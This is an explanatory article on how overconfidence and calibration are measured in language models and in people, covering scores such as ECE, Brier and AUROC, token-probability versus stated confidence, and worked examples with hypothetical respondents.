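# Overconfidence in language models and in people: confidence on right and wrong answers, from token probabilities and from stated confidence

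## What confidence is and how it is scored

Overconfidence means being surer of one's answers than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists have measured it in people since at least the 1970s, mostly by asking general-knowledge questions and then asking how likely each answer is to be right. Computer scientists now also measure it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in a live trivia competition and found that the models were surer than the people of their wrong answers and less sure of their right ones. Whether that difference is real or comes partly from how confidence was measured depends on what "sure" means, and researchers measure it in several ways.

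*Confidence* here is the probability that an answer is correct, as stated by the respondent or inferred by a researcher. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. A respondent, human or machine, is *calibrated* when confidence matches accuracy at every level, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. A respondent is *overconfident* when average confidence is higher than accuracy on the same set of answers, and *underconfident* when it is lower. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy, a method borrowed from psychology.

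*Discrimination*, a separate property, is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call it metacognitive sensitivity, and other psychologists prefer "resolution" or "relative accuracy".

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out a practical advantage of treating confidence as a probability. A rating of 4 on an experimenter's scale means little outside the experiment, but anyone can check a rating of 0.7 against how often answers given that rating are right.

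### Ten answers, scored three ways

Suppose a respondent called Ruth answers ten questions, gets seven right, and attaches a confidence to each answer.

| Ruth's confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy at this level | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | +10 points |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 100% | −30 points |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 33% | +17 points |

Her mean confidence is 74% and her accuracy is 70%, so she is overconfident by 4 points. Her mean confidence is 79% on the seven right answers (her *confidence when right*) and 63% on the three wrong ones (her *confidence when wrong*).

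The score that computer scientists report most often is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. With one bin for each of Ruth's three confidence levels, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.16. This is four times her net overconfidence, because her underconfidence at 70% offsets her overconfidence at the other two levels in the net figure but not in the ECE. The ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence.

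ECE also depends on the bins. If Ruth's 90% and 70% answers go into one bin, her ECE drops from 0.16 to 0.06, though her answers are the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

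$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Ruth's one wrong answer at 90% has a squared error of 0.81, while her four right answers at 90% have squared errors totaling 0.04. Her ten squared errors add up to 1.78, so her score, their average, is 0.178. Squaring the errors makes this a *proper* scoring rule, meaning respondents get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

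*AUROC* measures discrimination. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name from signal detection theory, but the quantity has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence. Ties count half, a convention that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out, so that pure chance comes to 0.5:

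$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Ruth's seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 6, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 3. Each tie counts as half, so her AUROC is (12 + 3)/21, or 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so hers would be the same if she had said 60%, 59% and 58% instead of 90%, 70% and 50%.

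### A calibrated respondent who cannot tell

Omar answers the same ten questions, gets the same seven right, and says "70%" every time. He is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 70% of his answers are right. But his AUROC is 0.5, since every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, and his stated confidence can't help a listener tell which three answers to distrust. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, gives this as the reason for never reporting ECE alone, because a model that states its average accuracy as its confidence on every question will look well calibrated.

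Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, a contrived subject who gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, and who is right 60% of the time. Her AUROC is a perfect 1, but her confidence averages 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Mean confidence | When right | When wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 74% | 79% | 63% | 0.16 | 0.178 | 0.71 |
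| Omar (always 70%) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| The 90%-or-80% subject | 60% | 86% | 90% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1.00 |

Which of these failings is worse depends on whether a listener can correct for it. A listener who learned that this subject is always wrong when she says "80%" would no longer be misled by her. Relabelling Omar's confidence levels would not help, because they carry no information about which of his answers are right.

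The Brier score combines the two properties, and a decomposition that Fleming and Lau take from the meteorological literature shows how much each contributes. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration penalty, minus a credit for sorting answers into levels with different accuracy. For Ruth that is 0.210 + 0.031 − 0.063 = 0.178. Omar has no penalty and no credit, so his score is 0.210, and Ruth scores better despite her worse calibration. The 90%-or-80% subject has such a large calibration penalty that she would have scored better (0.240) by saying "60%" every time.

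AUROC can mislead when people and models differ in accuracy on the same questions. Fleming and Lau stress that the same person will seem to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one, so a model that answers more questions correctly than people do might earn a higher AUROC without being any better at judging its own answers. They prefer to divide a respondent's discrimination by what an ideal self-judge would achieve at the same level of performance. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers went unused in the confidence ratings. But the method assumes two-way choices of roughly constant difficulty, which trivia questions seldom offer.

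### How psychologists get a number out of people

The most common method is to ask for a percentage after each answer. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) uses as its example a classic 1977 study that asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because a blind guess between two options is right half the time. Per-answer percentages are easy to collect and are enough to calculate every score above, but respondents gain nothing by taking the rating seriously.

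A researcher can instead ask at the end how many answers were right. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of judgment from people and chatbots, a rating for each answer and then an estimated total. The total gives a direct measure of overconfidence but not of discrimination, since it does not distinguish one answer from another. The two methods also give different results in people. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) set out a theory that predicts a systematic difference between confidence in single answers and the estimated number right, and two experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues found that difference. A comparison that used percentages from a model and totals from people would mix this difference between methods with any difference between the model and people.

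The third approach is to pay people according to their confidence and whether they are right. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, had students judge which of two circles held more dots and tested three ways of eliciting confidence, each on a separate group. One group gave an unpaid rating from 0 to 100. Another chose among pairs of payments set by the Brier score. The pair equivalent to 90% confidence paid 9.9 euro cents for a right answer and 1.9 for a wrong one, and the pair equivalent to 50% paid 7.5 cents either way.

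Payment encourages respondents to try harder, but it also lets their attitude to risk affect the confidence they report. Someone who hates losing will take the safe 7.5 cents even when fairly sure of their answer. The last group therefore started with a ticket that paid out if their answer was right, and named the lowest chance of winning at which they would swap it for an ordinary lottery ticket. Both tickets carry the same prize, so a dislike of risk should not affect the choice. Massoni and colleagues found that this method came closest to the confidence that signal detection theory predicts from performance.

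The size of the stakes can affect how willing people are to bet on their answers. In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010), thirteen people judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet low or high on being right. The low bet was always 50 pence, and the high bet ranged from £1 to £10. As the high bet grew, people placed it less often on correct answers, although they were no worse at spotting words. A model in which losses weigh more than equal gains accounted for this pattern.

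A *buzz*, the central measure in the GRACE competition, is a commitment of this kind. The player interrupts the question and must answer, winning or losing points. Because a player either buzzes or doesn't, buzzes give two rates instead of an average. The *hit rate* is how often a respondent commits when right, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often they commit when wrong. Suppose Ruth buzzes only when she is at least 90% confident, and so commits on 4 of her 7 right answers and 1 of her 3 wrong ones. If she lowers her threshold to 70%, she commits on 6 of the 7 and still only 1 of the 3. Her confidence is the same in both cases, but she looks much less sure of her right answers with the higher threshold. A low hit rate can come from low confidence or from a high threshold, and we can't tell which from buzzes alone.

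### Three meanings of overconfidence

The word itself has caused trouble. Moore and Healy found that psychologists were using it for three different things:

- *Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did. A student who believes she got five out of ten when she got three has overestimated her score.
- *Overplacement* is thinking one did better than others when one did not, as when a student guesses that she came top and half the class beat her.
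- *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. The usual test asks for a range that is 90% sure to contain, say, the length of the Nile. People's ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

Overestimation and overplacement change in opposite directions as a task gets harder. Moore and Healy gave 82 students a series of ten-question quizzes and asked them to assign a probability to each of the eleven possible scores. The students overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes, expecting an average of 1.50 correct answers and getting 0.71. They slightly underestimated their scores on the easy quizzes, expecting 8.64 and getting 8.86. When people compare themselves with others, however, they tend to think they are worse at hard tasks and better at easy ones.

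A percentage attached to each answer can reflect both overestimation and overprecision, but it cannot separate them. Someone who is too sure that "liqueur" is right overrates both their performance on that question and the precision of their knowledge. Moore and Healy separated the two by asking about the total score, where someone can be far too certain of having done badly, which is overprecision without overestimation. A per-answer percentage cannot measure overplacement, because it involves no comparison with others. The GRACE result compares the confidence of models with the confidence of people, but it does not show that models think themselves better than people.

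### Tokens, logits and two kinds of model

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. For example, if there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The *token probability* is the probability of the token the model actually writes. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the preceding tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain. Researchers often use "logit" loosely to mean a token's probability or its logarithm, so *logit-based confidence* means confidence computed from token probabilities. *Verbalised confidence* is the number or phrase a model writes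 when asked how sure it is. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers that users like. The chatbots most people know are instruction-tuned.

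## Token probabilities and stated confidence: how each works and where they disagree

Logit-based confidence is simplest to compute when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The researcher reads off the probability the model gave to that letter. But some of the probability goes to tokens that are not options. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to "B", 0.12 to "A", 0.06 to "C", 0.02 to "D", another 0.02 to a lower-case "b", and the remaining 0.18 to words such as "The" that could start a sentence. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, take the most probable token for each option and divide the highest of these probabilities by their sum. This gives 0.60/0.80, or 75%, while the raw probability is 60%, and neither figure is wrong.

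### Answers of several tokens

Most trivia answers take more than one token, so researchers have to combine the tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model answers "George Bernard Shaw" in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99.

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.99) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.99 | 0.83 |
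| Least likely token | lowest of the three | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.99 | 0.56 |

The product, which is the probability of this exact wording, falls with every extra token. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and a hundred to less than 0.01, so a long answer looks doubtful however likely each word was. The geometric mean corrects for length by taking the *n*th root of the product of *n* tokens:

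$$c = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

Ten tokens at 0.95 then score 0.95. But the geometric mean is not the probability of any event, so there is no particular reason for it to match accuracy. Both means also let near-certain tokens hide a doubtful one. The doubt about Shaw is at "Bernard", where the model might have named another George; after that, the surname is almost certain. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, therefore also tried using only the tokens that state the result, such as "35" at the end of a worked solution.

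The choice of rule can make the same model look overconfident or underconfident. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a set of school maths problems. When they asked only for its best guesses, it got 11.5% right. The ECE was 0.72 with the geometric mean and 0.08 with the product, although the AUROC was about 0.70 with either rule. When they asked the model to reason first, it got 52.3% right, and the product's ECE was also 0.523. The two figures match because the product included every word of the reasoning, which made it practically zero for every answer.

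### One answer, many wordings

Even an ideal rule for combining token probabilities would give the probability of one wording, and the same answer can have several wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Suppose a model asked for the first president would write "George Washington" 50% of the time, "Washington" 30%, "President Washington" 10% and "John Adams" 10%. It has a 90% chance of answering correctly, but its most likely wording has a probability of only 50%. Over many questions like this one, the model would look underconfident by 40 percentage points. Questions whose answers have one usual form, such as a year, would not have this problem.

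A wrong answer can also be worded in several ways, which splits its probability among the wordings and lowers the probability of each. This split could explain low token probabilities on right answers, but it can't explain high ones on wrong answers.

Lettered options avoid the problem because each answer can be given in only one way. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when it saw the options and answered with a letter. For open questions, a researcher can ask the same question several times and count how often each answer appears. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to each question, used a language model to group those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. The three wordings of Washington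 would count as one answer, with about nine of the ten samples.

Sampling takes several runs per question, but it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. Xiong and colleagues compared the agreement among five sampled answers from GPT-3.5 with the confidence it stated in a single answer. Averaged over five datasets, the AUROC was 0.73 for agreement and 0.56 for stated confidence.

### Asking the model whether it is right

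Kadavath and colleagues found another way to handle answers that can be worded differently, which they named *P(True)*. The model first answers freely. The researcher then shows it the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If "True" gets 0.72 and "False" gets 0.18, P(True) is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 80%. The verdict is a single token however the model worded its answer. P(True) is still logit-based confidence, because the researcher reads it from token probabilities instead of asking the model to write a number.

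The models' P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples, and less so without them. It also improved when the model was shown several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Without those samples, models tended to judge their own answers plausible. Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of "True" for GPT-3.5 from samples. This estimate was slightly worse calibrated than the share of the largest group on all three of their datasets.

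### Asking for a number

Researchers can get a model's verbalised confidence by prompting for it, without access to token probabilities. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) told each model to select the letter of the correct answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 100, in a fixed format with no comment. Other researchers ask for the confidence in a second message, or in a separate chat that shows the model the answer. Tian and colleagues also asked for several guesses with a probability for each. With GPT-3.5 on school science questions, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.23 for one guess to 0.07 for four. Psychologists get a similar improvement from people by asking them to consider alternatives.

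Telling the model what attitude to take made little difference to its calibration. Xiong and colleagues found that one version of ChatGPT had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27 when told it was "a confident GPT" and 0.28 when told it was "a cautious GPT".

The researcher then has to extract the number from the text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, looked for a number after the label "Probability:" and otherwise took the first number between 0 and 1. They discarded replies with no usable number. For one model on one dataset, they discarded about a tenth of the replies, many of which had hit the length limit before reaching the probability. Discarding replies can bias the result. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies, which were a tiny share of their data but in which a model expressed doubt with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

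Some researchers have the model choose a phrase, which they then convert to a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%), and gave the range for each in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues used six, and counted "very certain" as 1.0, "fairly certain" as 0.8, and so on down to 0 for "very uncertain". The conversion can matter more than the model's choice of phrase. Tian and colleagues first converted phrases using a survey in which 123 people gave the probability they associated with each one. They then replaced those probabilities with the model's accuracy when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on the science questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.15 to 0.03, although the model's phrases were the same.

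When models state their confidence as a number, they use few different values. Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidence levels were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and suggested that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. Newer models vary more. In the life-expectancy test of Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence levels stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61% for *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Among the reasoning models, the share ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5.

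Rounding produces ties, and ties push AUROC towards 0.5. Xiong and colleagues report an extreme case in which GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the school maths problems correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence, like Omar's "70%", could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones. Recent models still give tied ratings. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Gemma 4, an open Google model, gave a rating of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on a hard multiple-choice benchmark when it could choose any number from 0 to 100.

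### The early comparisons

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They found stated confidence usually better calibrated than what they called the model's conditional probabilities. These are the ECEs for GPT-4:

| Dataset | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
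|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

This result compares stated confidence with estimates of token probabilities, which Tian and colleagues made from the ten samples because most of these models did not provide the probabilities, though later papers often cite it as a win over token probabilities themselves. The advantage of stated confidence was also mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues measured discrimination by accuracy on the answers left after discarding the least confident ones. On this measure, GPT-4's samples and its stated confidence were close on TriviaQA and SciQ, and the samples did better than stated confidence for Claude 1 and Llama 2 on TriviaQA.

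Xiong and colleagues used token probabilities from GPT-3 and found that they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The AUROC was 0.605 for token probabilities and 0.522 for stated confidence, a gap they called narrow. Both figures are close to chance (0.50). On professional law questions, stated confidence was at chance, while the probability of the key token reached 0.61.

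Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, also favoured token probabilities. They put questions from Google searches to Llama 2, Mistral, ChatGPT and another version of GPT-3.5, and asked each model to add "certain" or "uncertain" to its answer. For the token measure, they averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities, which ranks answers the same way as the geometric mean, and counted an answer as confident if the average passed a threshold. ChatGPT's stated confidence matched whether it was correct for 53% of answers, and the token measure did so for 67%.

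Ni and colleagues gave the token measure an advantage by choosing its threshold on a fifth of the questions to match correctness as closely as possible. The best threshold varied a lot between datasets. The stated answers, "certain" and "uncertain", were not tuned. For Llama 2, which got 30% of the questions right, the tuned token measure matched correctness 72.5% of the time, while calling every answer uncertain would have matched it 70.4% of the time. For ChatGPT, calling every answer uncertain would have matched correctness 58% of the time, so the token probabilities did help there.

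### Right and wrong answers separately

The medical study by Bentegeac and colleagues is the largest of these comparisons on a single exam. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. All nine stated confidence above 80%, whether right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high but more spread out, and when the models were wrong, they often divided the probability among several answer letters. For Phi-3-Mini, the weakest model, the AUROC was 0.51 for stated confidence and 0.71 for token probability. For GPT-4o, the strongest, it was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability.

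Bentegeac and colleagues report how often right answers and wrong answers exceeded a confidence threshold, which are in effect hit rates and false-alarm rates. The same rates can be calculated from Ni and colleagues' results.

| Model and study | Stated: right answers | Stated: wrong answers | Token: right answers | Token: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Ni and colleagues) | 87% | 73% | 53% | 22% |
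| Llama 2 7B (Ni and colleagues) | 94% | 76% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 95% | 91% | 66% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 90% | 72% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-4o (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 66% | 26% | 79% | 13% |

In four of the five rows, the model looks sure of nearly every answer by its stated confidence, but much less sure by its token probabilities, whether the answer is right or wrong. A researcher would conclude from stated confidence that these models are too sure when wrong, but could conclude from token probabilities that they are not sure enough when right. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds, which both teams set to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. Bentegeac and colleagues chose theirs using the same answers they scored, at 99% token probability for Llama 3.1 70B and 85% stated confidence.

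Single-letter answers with no reasoning are also the easiest case for token probabilities. Michael and colleagues had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models reason before answering. In an appendix comparing the two methods, the ECEs were similar, with stated confidence slightly better calibrated in most cases. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, the reverse of what Ni and colleagues found with their threshold. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were also in the medical study, so a difference between models can't explain the different results. The results don't contradict each other, however, because the medical study mainly compared discrimination, while Michael and colleagues compared calibration.

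### The same answers, read in different places

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. Kim and Kang tested how much this affects the comparison between token probabilities and stated confidence, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, for 20 combinations in all. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. One condition used the question alone, and another used the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

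| | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average token score (geometric mean) | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Token score below accuracy | 18 of 20 combinations | none |
| AUROC of token score | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The models looked underconfident in the first condition and overconfident in the second, though their answers were the same. The method that better separated right answers from wrong ones also changed. Stated confidence had the higher average AUROC against the bare question, while token probability had the higher average against the original prompt. The reversal was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 combinations.

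Most of the change in AUROC came from adding an instruction to answer with a short guess. This is probably because a chatbot given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence, so it gives a two-word answer a low probability even when its full sentence would name the same person. In a multiple-choice format, where even the simplest prompt asks for a letter, changing the prompt had little effect on AUROC and never changed which method did better.

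Kim and Kang point out that researchers take token probabilities from different places and sometimes don't report which. This makes it hard to settle the disagreement between Tian et al. and Ni et al., who also estimated the model's probabilities and defined success differently. For the same reason, an average token probability alone can't show that a model is underconfident when right. The same caution applies to the GRACE competition, which used both methods.

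### Reasoning models and closed models

Token probabilities have become harder to use as a measure of confidence as models have started to reason in writing. If a model writes "therefore the answer should be C", it then gives the letter C a probability near 1, even if it expressed doubts earlier in its reasoning. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities and stated confidence in their main analysis, but moved the comparison to an appendix because of this problem.

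One solution is to read the probability before the model has given its answer. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Gemini Flash 3, a Google reasoning model, in which the researchers cut off the reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning, and the probabilities were not yet extreme. But the cut-off point is arbitrary, and much of the model's uncertainty may come from the choice between lines of reasoning, which no single token's probability measures.

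Kumaran compared token probability with stated confidence in models answering with and without reasoning. In four models that answered without reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3), token probability was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 across two benchmarks, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. With reasoning switched on, neither measure was clearly better. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could get token probabilities (Gemini Flash 3 on four benchmarks and Qwen 3 on three). The older finding that token probabilities are better at this, which Steyvers and Peters describe as consistent across studies, therefore may not hold for reasoning models.

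The other limit is that researchers can't always get token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither gave users token probabilities in 2024. Michael and colleagues could not get usable ones from DeepSeek or from OpenAI's o3. For GPT-4o, they got probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step, so they counted any missing option as zero. For many widely used models, outside researchers can collect stated confidence but not token probabilities. They can still use sampling, but it requires repeated runs.

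### Why the two can disagree

Stated confidence and token probability are only weakly correlated in how they rank answers, so stated confidence is not simply a report of token probability. Ni and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.37 on their main dataset, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Kumar and colleagues found an average of 0.42 for GPT-4 and about zero for the original GPT-3. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that token log-probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence.

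Token probability measures how likely a particular wording is at a given point in a text. That depends partly on whether the answer is true, but also on how many other ways there are to write it and on what the prompt asked for. A false sentence can also be made of likely words, as in Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word fits the words before it.

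Stated confidence is itself generated text. A model writes "95" because that number is likely to follow that kind of question and answer, and nothing in the procedure makes the number depend on the probabilities of the words the model has already written. Like token probabilities, stated confidence varies with the wording of the answer. Kim and Kang showed this by giving models a ready-made answer and letting them write only the probability. For trivia answers with two accepted forms, models stated 15 points more confidence, on average, in the standard form than in a listed alternative. The standard form of a right answer got only 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question.

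Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. After each model had answered and stated its confidence, Kumaran asked it to choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average, while token probability predicted both about equally well. This could happen even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, as long as the model withheld answers when the estimate was low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects how likely the model is to give an answer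 rather than withhold it, whether or not the answer is right.

Kumar and colleagues collected two answers from GPT-4 in which token probability and stated confidence disagree, in opposite directions. Asked where one would be concerned about finding a cavity, the model chose "teeth" with a token probability of 0.69 and rated itself "very certain". Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", it chose "school" with a token probability of 0.99 but rated itself "not certain". School is the obvious choice, but the question doesn't contain enough information to know where the friends met.

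## What confidence on right and wrong answers can show: the theory

Unless they already know which answers are right, even perfectly calibrated respondents will have less than full confidence in some right answers and some confidence in some wrong ones. So even if confidence were measured perfectly, the first result would not be enough to show underconfidence, nor the second to show overconfidence.

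### Sorting a calibrated respondent's answers

Suppose Nadia answers 100 questions, 50 at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. She is calibrated, so she gets 45 of the first group right and 30 of the second.

| Nadia's confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 75% | 78% | 66% |

Her average confidence is (45 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6)/75 = 0.78 on her right answers and (5 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6)/25 = 0.66 on her wrong ones. She is 22 points short of certainty when right and about two-thirds sure when wrong, but neither figure is evidence of a mistake in her confidence.

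The same calculation works for any calibrated respondent. An answer given at confidence *c* has a probability *c* of being right, so high-confidence answers make up more of the right answers than of the wrong ones. If E stands for the average over all answers, then

$$\text{confidence when right} = \frac{E[c^2]}{E[c]}, \qquad \text{confidence when wrong} = \frac{E[c]-E[c^2]}{1-E[c]}$$

For Nadia, E[*c*] is 0.75 and E[*c*²] is 0.585, which gives 0.78 and 0.66 again.

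Medical statisticians use the same result for predictions of disease, with patients in place of right answers and healthy people in place of wrong ones. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) writes it in terms of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the predictions:

$$\text{when right} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}, \qquad \text{when wrong} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

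Nadia's standard deviation is 0.15, so her confidence is 3 points above her average when she is right and 9 points below it when she is wrong, a gap of 12 points. Omar said "70%" every time, so his confidence has no spread and no gap. The largest possible variance is μ(1 − μ), which requires 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* points out that the gap equals the variance of the predictions divided by this maximum. The gap therefore measures discrimination.

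Like Nadia, Idris is calibrated and gets 75% right, but he gives half his answers at 80% confidence and half at 70%. His average confidence is 75% when right and 74% when wrong. He is less sure than Nadia of his right answers and surer of his wrong ones, the pattern Sung and colleagues found when they compared models with people. Neither Idris nor Nadia is overconfident or underconfident; Idris is just worse at telling his right answers from his wrong ones.

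Confidence on wrong answers also depends on accuracy. Suppose a calibrated respondent gives half her answers at 99% confidence and half at 91%. She is right 95% of the time, and her average confidence when she is wrong is 92%. That is far above Nadia's 66% because this respondent knows more. High confidence in wrong answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the respondent's accuracy.

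The gap between confidence on right and wrong answers is a clean measure of discrimination only for calibrated respondents. Fleming and Lau's subject who gave 90% to right answers and 80% to wrong ones had perfect discrimination by AUROC, but her gap was only 10 points because she used only a small part of the confidence scale.

### The test for real underconfidence

To test for underconfidence, a researcher has to group the answers by confidence and check how many in each group were right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, gives the example of statements rated 80% likely to be true. If only 70% of them are true, the respondent is overconfident, and if 95% are, the respondent is underconfident. A respondent is underconfident at confidence *c* when more than a share *c* of the answers given at that confidence are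 right. Low average confidence on right answers is a different quantity, because it is calculated only from answers already known to be right.

A single answer can't show whether someone is overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that one false statement rated 70% does not discredit the rating, but 10,000 statements rated 70% would if only 25 were true. Small groups of answers are not much better. Ruth got both of her 70% answers right, but this is weak evidence of underconfidence because a calibrated respondent would do the same 49% of the time. Even with 100 answers at 80%, a calibrated respondent could easily get anywhere from 72 to 88 right. Pooling many people's answers gives larger groups, but one person's underconfidence can then cancel another's overconfidence.

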